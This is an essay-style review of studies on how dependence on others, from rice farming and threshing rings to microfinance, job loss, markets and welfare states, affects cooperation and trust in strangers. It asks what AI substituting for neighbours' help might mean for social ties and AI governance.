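The best way to rule out self-selection would be to assign people to their work at random, and the Chinese government once came close to doing this. The case comes from a dispute over whether growing rice makes people more collectivistic, meaning that they have tighter bonds and stronger duties within close relationships. Paddy rice takes about twice as much labour as wheat, and neighbouring farmers have to coordinate their irrigation. Thomas Talhelm and colleagues argued in 2014 that growing rice had therefore made southern China more collectivistic than the wheat-growing north. Ruan, Xie and Zhang (2014), in *Does rice farming shape individualism and innovation?*, objected that the analysis had a biased sample, measurement error and badly specified models. When they corrected these problems, most of the findings disappeared. They also didn't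 find the predicted pattern in other data on collectivism.

*People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* (Talhelm and Dong, 2024) answered part of this criticism with a much cleaner comparison. In the 1950s, the government set up two state farms 56 kilometres apart in the northern region of Ningxia. Only one could grow rice, mainly because most of the other's land was too high above the Yellow River to irrigate cheaply. Officials sent veterans, ordinary citizens and urban youths to both farms, apparently without considering which crops they knew how to grow. They divided young people from a rice-growing province almost equally between the two.

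About 60 years later, the researchers tested 234 farmers, most of whom had grown up on the farms. In one task, the farmers imagined business deals with a friend and with a stranger, either of whom might be honest or dishonest, and could pay to reward or punish the other person. Rice farmers favoured the friend over the stranger by about $24 more than wheat farmers did, roughly half the difference that an earlier study found between students in Singapore and the United States. Rice farmers also drew themselves smaller relative to their families, which psychologists treat as a sign of lower individualism.

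This study deals with self-selection better than the others, but it still compares only two farms. A popular manager or a bitter quarrel decades ago could still affect how people on one of them behave, and matching individual farmers by age and income wouldn't remove that influence. The study also found only small effects, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Studies of apes also compare few groups. In *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos* (Girard-Buttoz, Surbeck and colleagues, 2020), chimpanzees, which defend territory together, kept each other better informed about a model viper than the less interdependent bonobos did, but the comparison involved only five communities.

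The evidence makes it fairly likely that joint work has some effect on how people cooperate. Each study's result has an alternative explanation, but that explanation differs from study to study. For example, cooperative ancestors might explain the Brazilian result, but they probably don't explain the Chinese one, because officials decided who went to which farm.

### Friends and strangers

The farms differed most in how people treated the stranger, with rice farmers punishing a dishonest stranger more harshly than wheat farmers did. Talhelm and Dong warn that collectivism is not general friendliness, since it can involve strong duties to friends and family and weaker ties to everyone else. People who need each other may just favor their own group over outsiders. This is a serious limitation for AI governance, which relies on trust in strangers.

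Other, more encouraging evidence suggests that people extend cooperative habits to strangers. The sea fishermen gave more to an orphanage outside their own community, though they had no stake in its children. In *Social efficiency orientation in rice culture*, Chew, Choo and colleagues had 1,213 students at Beijing universities play anonymous games with each other. Students born in provinces with more rice farming entrusted more money to their partners and put more into a common pot, but they were no more likely to return money they had been entrusted with. Their partners were strangers from all over China, but of the same age and education.

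Ge, He and Sarangi (2024), in *Reaping what you sow*, measured help outside the laboratory. They used a natural geographic boundary where rice farming changes abruptly to help separate the effect of rice from gradual differences between north and south. Where rice took up a larger share of farmland, people more often lent each other money, looked after each other's relatives and helped each other find work. These are favours between people who know each other, so they are evidence about personal dependence but don't show whether people also trust strangers more.

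Huang, Santos and Smyth (2023), in *Paddy and Prejudice*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. Using data from China and 12 other Asian societies, they find that people in traditional paddy areas are less prejudiced against outsiders. They attribute this to trade, which grew because paddy land produces more food per field, and which brought people into contact with outsiders. They think the shared work of irrigating and planting probably had the opposite effect, by binding locals together against everybody else. If they are right, trade made rice regions more open to outsiders despite how much neighbours needed each other.

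*Climate Risk, Cooperation and the Co-Evolution of Culture and Institutions* (2021), by the economists Johannes Buggle and Ruben Durante, fits this explanation well. It compares regions of Europe using climate data that go back to 1500 and modern surveys of whether people think most others can be trusted. Trust is higher where temperature and rainfall used to vary more from year to year, and where rainfall varied more from place to place. The second result suggests that today's trust goes back to farmers' need for ties beyond their own village. A farmer whose crop failed in a drought could get little help from neighbours whose crops had failed too, so he needed somebody further away who had rain.

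This is a correlation over several centuries, and regions with unusual weather may be unusual in other ways. But Buggle and Durante compare regions within the same country, which removes the effect of national laws and history. They also find that the weather of past centuries predicts trust better than recent weather does, and that weather in the growing season matters most, a pattern that would be hard to explain without farming.

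Whom people depend on seems to matter a lot. Relying on a crew or an irrigation group makes people more cooperative within the group and has mixed effects outside it, while relying on those further away seems to make people more open to strangers. These studies give little reason to expect less trust in strangers if AI mostly replaces favours between friends, but more reason to worry if it replaces the distant tradespeople and professionals whom people had to learn to trust.

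### Who punishes

The evidence on norm enforcement is weaker than the evidence on trust. In the ultimatum game, players who refuse a low offer enforce a norm by giving up money to punish unfairness. The lowest offer that fishermen would accept was about the same at the sea as at the lake, so those who rely on sharing did not seem more willing to punish. Almost half of all the players would have accepted an offer of nothing.

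The fishermen's explanations differed, however. Sea fishermen said that a person who made a low offer might have a good reason, such as paying for medicine. Many lake fishermen saw nothing wrong with low offers and preferred a little money to none. Gneezy and colleagues also asked the players who made the offers for the least they would have accepted in the other role. Among these players, sea fishermen set a higher minimum than lake fishermen, 1.83 points out of ten against 1.27. Sea fishermen may hold a stricter norm but be reluctant to punish someone whose circumstances they don't know. People who work together every day in a crew would usually know each other's circumstances.

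The evidence from small-scale societies doesn't settle the question either. The Machiguenga, who hardly need each other, refused only one of 21 offers even though most were very low, as the theory predicts. The Aché of Paraguay, who share meat widely and rank just below the whalers for dependence, refused none of 51. But nearly all of those offers were close to half, so the Aché had little to punish.

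The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, may be the most revealing case. They share a great deal of meat and complain about it. Henrich and colleagues describe hunters who wait outside the camp until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. In the anonymous game, the Hadza offered only 33% on average and refused almost a quarter of all offers. They share in daily life because they fear what others will do if they don't. Much of their cooperation depends on people being willing to confront those who keep food for themselves. If a substitute for shared meat made people less willing to confront them, sharing could decline quickly even if nobody had become more selfish.

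Surveys link interdependent work with stricter social norms. Talhelm and English (2020), in *Historically rice-farming societies have tighter social norms in China and worldwide*, found that people in China's rice provinces report tighter norms than people in nearby wheat provinces. They attribute the difference to rice farmers' need to coordinate water use and exchange labour. Strict norms can stop one farmer from draining another's field, but they can also keep someone from reporting a powerful neighbour.

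The political scientist Elinor Ostrom came to a related conclusion from decades of research on community-managed forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. Her paper *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems* (2009) lists ten conditions that affect whether users organise to protect what they share, including how important the resource is to them. Where self-management succeeds, users either get a substantial part of their living from the resource or value it highly for other reasons. Otherwise, making and enforcing rules may not be worth the effort. The member of the translators' forum made the same calculation when an AI could replace most of the help she got there.

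Ostrom's evidence comes from many case studies and doesn't provide a single effect size. The people in it depend on a resource and, through it, on one another's restraint, which may be closer to AI governance than a whale hunt is. Citizens can want a safe power grid without liking each other, but they need a stake in it. Dependence won't produce rules by itself, since it is only one of ten conditions. People who need tonight's catch to feed their children may also be the least able to limit their fishing.

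### What neither side could copy

In most of these studies, people depended on others much like themselves. The economist Saumitra Jha, in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), studied two groups who needed each other because they could do different things. In the Middle Ages, Muslims had a large advantage in trade across the Indian Ocean, partly because the pilgrimage to Mecca brought merchants together from many countries. Hindus in India's port towns could sell their goods overseas through these merchants. Hindus couldn't take over the trade themselves, because they couldn't join the pilgrimage and couldn't gain the merchants' contacts in Arabia by looting their shops.

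Jha compared these ports with otherwise similar towns. Between 1850 and 1950, the former medieval ports were about five times less prone to riots between Hindus and Muslims, even though their populations were more mixed. Between 1950 and 1995, they were still half as prone. Riots measure conflict between groups and are weak evidence of whether individuals trust each other, but they are real violence rather than behaviour in a laboratory game. To check that peaceful towns hadn't just attracted trade, Jha used the location of natural harbours to predict where medieval ports would arise. This check is helpful but not conclusive, because a harbour could affect a town in other ways, such as by making it richer.

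The Muslim merchants were safe because they were very hard to replace and because both communities profited from the trade. Trade alone would not have protected them. If Hindu merchants could have learned the overseas business in a few years, they would have gained by driving their competitors out. Advanced AI is likely to make such groups easier to replace, because a machine could supply a foreign language, a legal specialism or knowledge of a distant market that only one group used to provide. People may still trade with the group, but they would lose less by turning against it.

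However, the tolerance lasted much longer than the need for it. Europeans broke Muslim dominance of the ocean trade about two centuries before the riots that Jha counted. Jha attributes the lasting peace to local institutions that grew up around the trade and kept shaping how people worked and organised. The Chinese rice farm provides a smaller example. Water shortages there mean that about a third of the farmers grow other crops each year. These farmers were just as collectivistic as those growing rice at the time, though they still lived among rice farmers and would soon be growing rice again.

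Both cases suggest that a society could keep cooperating long after the need that led to the cooperation has gone. That is reassuring for communities with strong institutions, but less so for people who have yet to build any, such as migrants and locals in a new city, or countries only now starting to negotiate over AI. The port towns built their institutions while each side still had something the other couldn't get anywhere else.

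## What happened when people gained a substitute for their neighbours?

The crews at sea and the lone fishermen on the lake had mostly worked that way all their lives, so comparing them can't show what happens when people who need each other gain a substitute. To study that, researchers need a substitute that reaches some communities before others, and they need to track who still visits whom. Economists have done this at least twice in southern India, where the substitute was small loans.

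### Microfinance in Karnataka and Hyderabad

Microfinance companies lend small sums to poor households that banks mostly neglect, and borrowers typically repay in weekly instalments. A household that can get such a loan has less need to borrow from its neighbours.

Banerjee, Breza and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Social Network Structure in Response to Exposure to Formal Credit*, followed 75 villages in the state of Karnataka that had almost no microfinance in 2006. One lender planned to enter all of them but had reached only 43 when an industry crisis stopped its expansion. In 2006 and again in 2012, the researchers asked adults about 12 kinds of contact, including whom they visited, prayed with, borrowed rice or money from, and went to for advice or medical help. They counted two households as linked if their members had any one of these kinds of contact. In 2006, a household was linked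 to about 11% of the others in its village. By 2012, villages with microfinance had lost more links than villages without it, and the difference was 11% of all links.

In Hyderabad, a microcredit lender entered 52 of 104 neighbourhoods, chosen at random, in 2006 and the rest two years later. In 2010 the authorities halted microcredit, and everybody lost access at once. When researchers surveyed the city in 2012, nobody could get these loans, so the neighbourhoods differed only in how long they had had them. Two households were 22% less likely to be linked in the neighbourhoods that the lender had entered first, which suggests that the loans' effect on people's ties was still present two years after the loans stopped.

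Surprisingly, even households that were unlikely to borrow lost ties with each other. Only 18.5% of households in the Karnataka villages with microfinance took out a loan. If the damage had been confined to links that involved a borrower, nearly half of those links would have had to disappear, which isn't plausible. So the researchers trained a statistical model to predict which households would borrow if they could, and applied it to the villages without microfinance too. In those villages, two households that were both unlikely to borrow and were linked in 2006 had a 48% chance of still being linked in 2012. In villages with microfinance, the chance was 42%. Unlikely borrowers there also made fewer new links with each other, and in Hyderabad, too, unlikely borrowers had fewer links with each other where microfinance was available.

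In Karnataka, people unlikely to borrow lost advice links at almost the same rate as financial ones, even though a loan is no substitute for advice about which doctor to see. The evidence from Hyderabad is more mixed. Unlikely borrowers there reported somewhat fewer contacts for advice and company, but the drop could be due to chance. Likely borrowers reported about half a contact more, against an average of just under three, so the loans may even have helped them.

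Households that didn't use microfinance also lost financially. In Karnataka, unlikely borrowers ended up with about 560 rupees less in loans from friends, where the average was about 1,150, and about 840 rupees less from self-help groups, in which women lend to each other. In Hyderabad, their borrowing from friends held up, but they too borrowed less from self-help groups. They also became less able to maintain their spending when their income fell. For every 100 rupees of lost income, such a household cut its non-food spending by about 6 rupees in the late-entry neighbourhoods and about 13 in the early ones. Banerjee and colleagues don't claim that lost links explain all of this, because borrowers may have become less willing to help the poor in other ways.

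Neither result for the overall fall in links would be very persuasive alone. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if microfinance had no effect, is 0.077 in Karnataka and 0.062 in Hyderabad, both just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. But the team had its Karnataka result, and a theory to explain it, before it looked at the Hyderabad network data, so it couldn't shape the prediction to fit. Combining the two p-values with Fisher's method, a standard formula for independent tests, gives about 0.03. The evidence for losses among unlikely borrowers is much stronger, with p-values of 0.002 in Karnataka and 0.004 in Hyderabad.

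It is much less certain that unlikely borrowers lost more ties than borrowers did. That claim rests on Karnataka, where the p-value for existing links is 0.086 and rises to 0.292 after adjustment for other differences between households. The Karnataka study also has the weaker design, because the lender chose which villages to enter and those villages were larger. I would bet on the general finding that even people with little use for the loans lost ties, but not on the exact percentages.

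### The town square

Why would two households that never wanted a loan stop seeing each other? They still needed someone to borrow from, so if anything they should have become closer.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that most contact between people is unplanned. People go to the town square or the tea shop and see who is there. Old friends stay friends by running into each other, new friendships start the same way, and nobody can arrange to meet only the useful people.

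A stripped-down version of their model shows how the damage spreads. Let e be the share of evenings that someone spends at the square, and suppose that

e = (1 + v × e_B + w × e_N) / 4

The 1 is the pleasure of going out at all, and the 4 reflects the effort it takes. Borrowers turn up on a share e_B of evenings and non-borrowers on a share e_N. This person gets v out of meeting borrowers and w out of meeting non-borrowers. If v and w are 1 for everybody, everybody turns up half the time, because (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. Any two people are then at the square together on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of evenings.

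Once the loans arrive, borrowers gain only half as much from meeting anyone, so they cut back to (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) / 4 = 37.5% of evenings. Non-borrowers then find fewer people at the square and drop to about 47%. That gives borrowers even less reason to come, and attendance keeps falling until borrowers come on 35% of evenings and non-borrowers on 45%. Two non-borrowers now meet on 0.45 × 0.45 = 20% of evenings instead of 25%, although neither has borrowed and they value each other's company as much as before.

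In this example, borrowers' ties to each other still shrink the most. For non-borrowers to lose as much when borrowers stop coming and stop wanting to deal with them, as happened in Karnataka, they must have relied heavily on borrowers for loans. The model also fits the loss of advice, since people ask for advice at the same tea shop where they ask for money.

Kranton's market could also hurt people who would have preferred to go on swapping favours, but by giving their partners less reason to be reliable, whereas nobody at the town square lets anyone down. The researchers accept that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and one variant is that borrowers no longer have time to meet the others.

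### Insurance, cash and savings

Formal insurance has had a similar effect in south-western Uganda, at least in a game. In *Formal insurance and the dynamics of social capital*, Cecchi, Duchoslav and Bulte found evidence that insurance reduced how much villagers put into a common pot. The drop again came from people who hadn't taken up the new service, while the insured gave as much as before. Missed meetings seem an unlikely explanation for behaviour in a game. Perhaps the uninsured expected less from neighbours who no longer needed them.

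When a formal substitute weakens informal help, economists call it crowding out. It is common but not universal. Banerjee and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that a cash transfer programme in Mexico reduced the money that people gave each other privately. Another study they cite found that when Mexico's Progresa programme paid cash to eligible households, ineligible households also consumed more. Later work traced this through family networks. In Kenya, access to savings accounts increased transfers between people. In Nepal, researchers gave accounts to randomly chosen households, which then kept more of their existing links and formed more new ones with households that had no account. Even microfinance can bring the members of a borrowing group closer together.

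The difference may arise because people with savings have money to lend when a neighbour's roof leaks, while people with weekly loan repayments may have to refuse.

### The end of the threshing rings

Indian villagers got many things from each other besides credit. On grain farms in the American Midwest, machines ended the main occasion when a whole neighbourhood worked together.

Around 1900, the best equipment for threshing, which separates grain from straw, was a steam-powered rig that few farmers could afford. Groups of neighbours bought or hired one together and took it from farm to farm, working on each other's harvests in turn. When the US Department of Agriculture asked members of these threshing rings why they had bought a machine, many said that good rigs were hard to get and they had to wait for one. The work took a lot of people. The Iowan writer James Hearst, quoted in The Palimpsest,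 counted 26 to 28 hungry men. In a reminiscence about the rings, Pierson remembers threshing as one of the best social events of the year.

Technology had created this mutual need. Farm Collector's *Steam threshing rings* explains that before steam, farmers threshed individually with small machines. Neighbours came together because the best machine was too expensive for one family and took more people to run than one family had.

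The rings began to decline before anyone had a better way of threshing. In the late 1910s and early 1920s, manufacturers started selling small tractors that let a family do its own threshing, according to a Farm Collector review of J. Sanford Rikoon's history of threshing. Only remnants of the rings were left by the late 1940s, and the combine harvester, which reaps, threshes and winnows in one go, ended those over the next two decades. A combine in the 1940s needed a crew of three, according to Rootstalk's *Harvesting Wheat in the 1940s*. A ring that depended on two dozen men can't have survived many departures, so each family that bought a tractor probably made it harder for the rest to carry on.

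Some people who lived through this describe a serious loss. In *The combine changed the sociology of farm life*, Waelti writes of a "permanent loss of neighborhood identity and cohesion". Bob Harshbarger, in 1987 recollections published by the Shelby County Historical Society, called the modern harvest the first wedge between farmers. But these are old men's memories of their youth, and nobody measured trust before and after. Cars, the war and the growth of larger farms were also changing these neighbourhoods.

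The memories are also not all of decline. Waelti's neighbours went on filling silos together for a while. In the small wheat town that Rootstalk describes, three people with combines could already bring in a field, but the whole town still had a stake in the harvest. Churches cancelled their Wednesday services at harvest time, and everybody watched the sky for rain.

### When other people stop needing you

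A borrower in India or a farmer with a new tractor gained a substitute for other people. AI may also make people themselves easier to replace, and the closest evidence on how that affects them comes from people who have lost their jobs.

Laurence (2015), in *The redundancy trauma*, followed a sample of British adults from age 33 to age 50. Those who had been made redundant were 5% less likely to trust other people at 50, and nearly 9% less likely if work was central to their identity. Their distrust extended to people in general, not just employers. Finding new work didn't remove the effect, and people who had lost a job before they were 41, and not since, were as distrustful at 50 as those who had lost one more recently.

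People who lose a job may also withdraw from community life. Brand and Burgard's *Job Displacement and Social Participation over the Lifecourse* (2008) used more than 45 years of data on people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Those who had involuntarily lost a job once were 35% less likely to be involved in their communities, according to the University of Michigan's *Burgard and Brand's work finds social toll for job layoffs*. Among those who lost a job in their peak earning years, the gap remained at age 64.

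Lack of money can make it harder to volunteer or join a club, but it doesn't fully explain why people withdrew after losing their jobs. Brand and Burgard found that the fall in people's economic position and mental health explained very little of their withdrawal. *Decreased well-being after job loss*, a study of workers from Swiss plants that closed after the 2008 financial crisis, found that a new job didn't fully restore their well-being. Changes in their social standing and friendships explained this best.

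Brand's own explanation, though, is that people who lose their jobs feel that society has broken its side of a bargain, so they stop keeping theirs. The older workers in Wisconsin are evidence that the loss of being needed may not be the cause. Those who lost a job between 53 and 64 had also become dispensable, yet they took part in community life about as much as people who had kept their jobs. Brand suggests that they felt less shame because they could present the job loss as early retirement and some of their friends were cutting back too. If she is right, a wave of AI layoffs that hit nearly everyone might reduce each person's participation in community life less than a layoff does today, when most of the neighbours still have jobs.

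Losing a job can even lead people to spend more time with each other. In *Bowling alone or bowling at all?*, Kunze and Suppa (2017) studied Germans who lost their jobs because their plant had closed, so their own character was unlikely to be the reason. They went to fewer concerts and films, but they saw more of their friends and did more to help friends and neighbours. Their volunteering didn't change. The extra socialising faded as unemployment continued, while the extra helping mostly lasted.

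Researchers also disagree about how long trust stays damaged and in whom. *Social Trust and the Scars of (Youth) Unemployment*, which uses Swiss data from 2002 to 2023, finds lasting harm from unemployment in youth but none from unemployment in mid-life, when Laurence's subjects lost their jobs. *How persistent is generalised trust?* finds that British people's trust changes but tends to return to its earlier level, which is hard to reconcile with an effect that lasts nine years. Safety nets may explain some of the difference between countries. When Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Three Worlds of Trust* was published, its project had found lasting scars only in Britain and the United States, where welfare states are comparatively thin. The later Swiss result complicates that explanation, but it also suggests that graduates who can't find a first job because of AI may lose trust for longer than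 fifty-year-olds who lose their jobs to it.

### From loans and tractors to AI

The town square effect is the part of this evidence that applies most directly to AI, because it doesn't depend on credit. Suppose half the members of the translators' forum start asking an AI their questions instead. The other half still want to talk to colleagues, but they find fewer new threads and get slower answers, so they visit less often. Even people who avoid AI on principle would lose company. The Indian villagers lost advice as a side effect of getting loans. AI could have a larger direct effect on how much advice people get from each other, because advice is one of the main things it supplies.

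Ties may also return more slowly than the need for them, as happened in Hyderabad after the loans stopped. If a price rise or a ban cut people off from an AI they had come to rely on, they could need their neighbours again but no longer know them well.

Other features of the Indian case apply less well to AI. Weekly repayments reduced what borrowers could lend, whereas an AI that saves someone five hours a week leaves her with more time she could give to other people. In that respect it is closer to the savings accounts in Nepal. Someone in a large city also has separate social circles at work, at her children's school and online, so a decline in one needn't spread to the others as it might in a village where everyone meets in one place.

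It is even less certain that fewer ties weaken governance. The Indian studies measured contacts, loans and spending, but not trust in strangers. *Experiences matter* (Fairbrother, Mewes and colleagues, 2021) tested what changes trust by following the same Americans between 2006 and 2014. Job loss, income and confidence in political institutions affected trust, but social ties didn't. On this evidence, villagers could lose a tenth of their links without trusting strangers any less. AI would be more likely to damage trust by taking people's jobs, or by making their government look helpless, than by answering questions they used to ask a friend.

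Political behaviour seems fairly robust too. *Unemployment, Trust in Government, and Satisfaction with Democracy* (Bauer, 2018) found that becoming unemployed had little or no effect on either attitude among Swiss and Dutch people, although it clearly made them less satisfied with their lives. In Wisconsin, membership of political groups did not fall significantly among people who lost a job, possibly because the experience convinced some of them that politics mattered. People with a grievance about AI may well turn up to a meeting about it. The organisers might find it harder to reach everyone else, because campaigns often recruit through churches, charities and youth clubs, which were among the groups that people who lost jobs in Wisconsin were most likely to leave.

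## Why do rich market societies, where people need their neighbours less, often trust strangers more?

The Danish state pays for doctors, pensions and much of the care that relatives provide elsewhere, so a Dane can fall ill or lose a job without asking family for money. People in southern Europe, where the state provides less, rely more on their families. Yet in 1999 and 2000, about 70% of Danes said that most people can be trusted, against about 10% of Portuguese, according to *The social capital of European welfare states* (van Oorschot and Arts, 2005). If people cooperated mainly because they needed those around them, we would expect Danes to trust each other less than the Portuguese do.

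Anyone who worries that AI would weaken cooperation by making people need each other less has to explain why people in rich market societies, who need their neighbours less, often trust strangers more. Denmark could be a special case, but researchers have found much the same pattern among foragers, herders and hunters.

### People who buy their food

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran games in 15 small-scale societies and found that people who relied more on markets tended to make higher offers. Henrich then led a second round with better measures, described in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). It covered 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new. The team measured reliance on markets by the share of calories that households bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The share ranged from zero among the Hadza of Tanzania to 100%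 in Missouri and in Accra, Ghana.

One of the games was the dictator game, in which a player divides a day's wage with an anonymous partner. Nobody can reject or punish a selfish split, so the offer mostly reflects how fairly the player treats a stranger. Average offers ranged from 26% to 47% across populations, and reliance on markets accounted for about half of that variation. A 20-percentage-point increase in the share of food bought was associated with offers about 3.4 points higher in this game and about two points higher in the other two.

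Markets can't be the only route to fairness. The Au of Papua New Guinea buy about 1% of their calories, yet they made fairly generous offers in both rounds. A second population that the team added from Papua New Guinea was also generous. Christians and Muslims also offered more than followers of local religions, but this difference disappeared when the team controlled for continent.

Greater reliance on markets did not go with more norm enforcement. In one game, a third player could pay to punish someone who had divided money unfairly. If the sum was $100 and the divider kept $90, the third player could spend $10 of their own $50 to take $30 from the divider. People in larger communities punished more. The team's model predicts that the most common choice in a village of 50 is to punish no offer, and in a town of 5,000 to punish every offer below half. Reliance on markets made no difference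 in this game. In the ultimatum game, communities that relied more on markets punished slightly less than others of similar size.

Henrich's team explains this by how reputation spreads. In a small village, everybody hears about a cheat and can refuse to help him, but gossip works badly in a large town, so people have to punish cheats they barely know. If that is right, buying from strangers makes people fairer but not more willing to enforce rules, and overseeing AI requires both.

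### Hunters and nurses in the same village

Places with more trade usually also have more schools, roads and police, any of which could make people fairer. Greenland allows a better comparison, because hunters and fishermen who share their catch live in the same villages as nurses, teachers and shop workers.

Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, asked 543 people in 13 Greenlandic towns and villages to roll a die in private and report the number. Participants received 10 of 60 kroner for each dot they reported, and another participant got the rest. Someone who rolled a two and reported a five took 30 kroner from that person. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but honest reports should average 35 kroner, so the researchers could tell how much a group had lied. They told some participants nothing about the other person, told others only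 that a participant would lose money, and told the rest that this participant lived in their own town or village.

An earlier version of the study, in Agneman's *Essays on the Political Economy of Development* (2020), found that people who worked in hunting, fishing or boating claimed about 45 kroner on average when they didn't know who would lose, and about 10 kroner less when the loser was a fellow villager. People with jobs in the modern economy reported honestly in both cases. The pattern was weaker when Agneman divided people by whether they bought most of their food. Neither group cheated its own village, so those who relied on markets had extended their honesty to outsiders without becoming less honest with their neighbours.

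The differences remained when the researchers compared people in the same village and adjusted for income and education. But hunters and nurses may have differed before they chose their work. A method for separating cause from correlation gave larger estimates, but they were too imprecise to rule out chance (p = 0.26 for diet and 0.12 for employment). The study tested honesty towards an unidentified person, which isn't quite the same as honesty towards a known outsider.

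### Why close ties can hold back trust

Close families may partly explain why some societies trust strangers so little. In *The coevolution of kinship systems, cooperation, and culture*, Enke (2017) used records on 1,311 pre-industrial ethnic groups to measure how tightly each was organised into extended families. People whose ancestors lived in tight kinship systems trust their neighbours and think it important to help their own group. But they trust strangers little, and in experiments they cooperate poorly with outsiders and even cheat them. People whose ancestors had loose kinship ties cooperate widely and place less emphasis on helping their own group.

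The two kinds of society also enforce their rules differently. Tight-knit groups rely on shame, loyalty and direct punishment by people who know the offender. Loosely knit ones rely more on guilt, moral rules that apply to everyone, belief in a god who cares how people behave, and institutions with authority beyond any one group. Enke thinks these features developed together, so loose kinship shouldn't be singled out as the cause of trust. If so, loosely knit societies had centuries to develop a substitute for enforcement by relatives and neighbours, while a society whose ties AI loosened within twenty years might not have one ready.

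The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi offered a reason why reliable ties might hold back trust in strangers. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), which he wrote with Midori Yamagishi, distinguishes assurance, the expectation that someone will cooperate because it is in their interest, from trust, the expectation that they will cooperate even when you don't know enough to be sure.

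Suppose a shop owner pays her cousin $100 a month to do her accounts. She has assurance that he will do them well, because the family would hold it against him if he didn't. A stranger offers to do them for $80, but if he does them badly, she will have to pay her cousin another $100 to redo them. Hiring the stranger therefore saves her money on average only if the chance that he does them well is above 80%. She thinks 70% of strangers would do a good job, so she expects hiring one to cost $110 (80 + 0.3 × 100) and stays with her cousin. If the true figure is 90%, a stranger would cost her $90 on average. She is then wasting $10 a month, and she won't find out because she never tries anyone else.

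As strangers offer better deals, staying loyal costs more. At $60, even this shop owner would expect to save money by hiring the stranger. Someone who trusted strangers more would have switched at $80. On the Yamagishis' theory, trust in this way helps people leave safe relationships that have become a worse deal than they could get elsewhere.

Survey answers fit the theory, although many people think of Japan as the more trusting society. Yamagishi's *Cross-societal experimentation on trust* reports a comparison in which 47% of Americans but only 26% of Japanese said that people can be trusted. *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe) describes two experiments in which uncertainty about others' honesty led people to stick with particular partners, and those who trusted others more did so less often. *Trust and commitment under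 social uncertainty* (Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues, 1996) found both effects again in a Japanese experiment, but a third prediction from the theory failed. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is how trust changes across cultures* (2018), researchers also found Japanese people more willing than British people to make costly commitments to a relationship when these reduced their financial risk.

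If Yamagishi is right, weaker personal ties could be good for trust, because people who can't rely on relatives have to learn to deal with strangers.

### Does a generous state make citizens trust each other less?

Critics of the welfare state have long made an argument similar to the worry about AI. The sociologist James Coleman, for example, argued in 1982 that welfare programmes make people depend on the state instead of each other, and so damage social cohesion and mutual help. Supporters reply that generous welfare gives people the time and security to get involved with others. *Does Social Policy Crowd Out or Crowd In Social Trust?* (Akaeda, 2023) summarises the debate and tests the critics' claim, which is a form of crowding out.

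Van Oorschot and Arts tested the argument using interviews with 28,894 people in 23 European countries. Countries that spent more on welfare had more trusting citizens, with a correlation of 0.63. They also had citizens who took part in more voluntary organisations and put more into their friendships. But countries with large welfare states also tend to be rich. Adjusting for national income reduced the correlation with trust to 0.24, which could easily occur by chance with so few countries.

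The critics have some evidence. Van Oorschot and Arts compared individuals, adjusting for many other differences, and found that people in countries that spent more on welfare trusted others slightly less, although Scandinavians still trusted the most. People in the higher-spending countries were also more willing to excuse benefit fraud, tax evasion, lying and bribery. An earlier study found that, among people over 60, Scandinavians saw their friends and family the least, though this didn't hold for adults of all ages. *Crowding out and in* (Norton, 2011) describes another study, which found that fewer people volunteer to help the poor, the sick or the homeless where the state spends more on welfare.

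Later studies followed countries over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between countries, such as religion. Brewer, Oh and Sharma (2014), in *"Crowding in" or "crowding out"?*, studied 18 rich countries and found that for each extra percentage point of national income a country spent on welfare, its people were 4.7% more likely to trust others five years later.

Akaeda found that how a state distributes money matters more for trust than how much it distributes, using surveys of 158,266 people in 31 countries between 1981 and 2022. The share of household income that came from the state made no clear difference, but trust was higher when benefits went to everyone on similar terms and lower when they went mainly to the poor. On an index of targeting from −1 to 1, a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about six percentage points in the share of people who trusted others. A likely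 reason is that means tests divide citizens into those who pay and those who receive, and give each group a reason to suspect the other. The estimates are rougher than they look, because Akaeda had to fill in about half of the benefit figures from other years. *The welfare state and social capital in Europe* similarly finds that generous benefits go with stronger social ties and trust, while the sheer size of the welfare state goes with somewhat weaker ones.

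Together, these studies make it unlikely that replacing family help with state help reduces trust in strangers. Local volunteering may decline somewhat, as Coleman would have expected, but trust doesn't seem to decline with it.

### Which came first?

Perhaps countries built large welfare states because their people already trusted strangers. People pay high taxes more willingly if they believe that others pay too and don't cheat on benefits. Bergh and Bjørnskov tested this in 77 countries in *Historical Trust Levels Predict the Current Size of the Welfare State* (2011). They had no surveys from before the welfare state, so they estimated historical trust from the coldest month's temperature, whether the country is a constitutional monarchy, and whether its language lets speakers drop pronouns. Countries with higher estimated historical trust have higher public spending today.

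These stand-ins are odd, and at least one could affect spending directly, since a country that kept its king may also have avoided revolutions that would have changed its state. The descendants of Scandinavian emigrants provide more convincing evidence. According to ScienceNordic, people whose families left Scandinavia 70 or even 150 years ago trust others more than their compatriots do. The earlier families left before Scandinavia built its modern welfare states, so they must have taken their trust with them.

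Brewer and colleagues looked for the same effect and found that trust didn't predict later welfare spending. The two results are compatible if trust shaped the welfare state over generations and the welfare state now adds to trust. Bergh and Bjørnskov accept in *Historical Trust Levels Predict Current Welfare State Design* (2009) that universal benefits may in turn increase trust. Markets and trust could also strengthen each other, because people who expect strangers to be honest find it easier to trade with them.

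This makes the Danish example less reassuring. If Danes could stop relying on cousins because they already trusted strangers, their success doesn't show that a low-trust society could do the same. But the emigrants' trust, like the peace in India's old port towns, seems to have outlasted the conditions that produced it.

### Harmless loss or replacement?

Now suppose an AI can do the shop owner's accounts for $20. She no longer needs her cousin and has no reason to try the stranger either. Whether this matters depends on why rich societies kept their trust when people stopped relying on neighbours.

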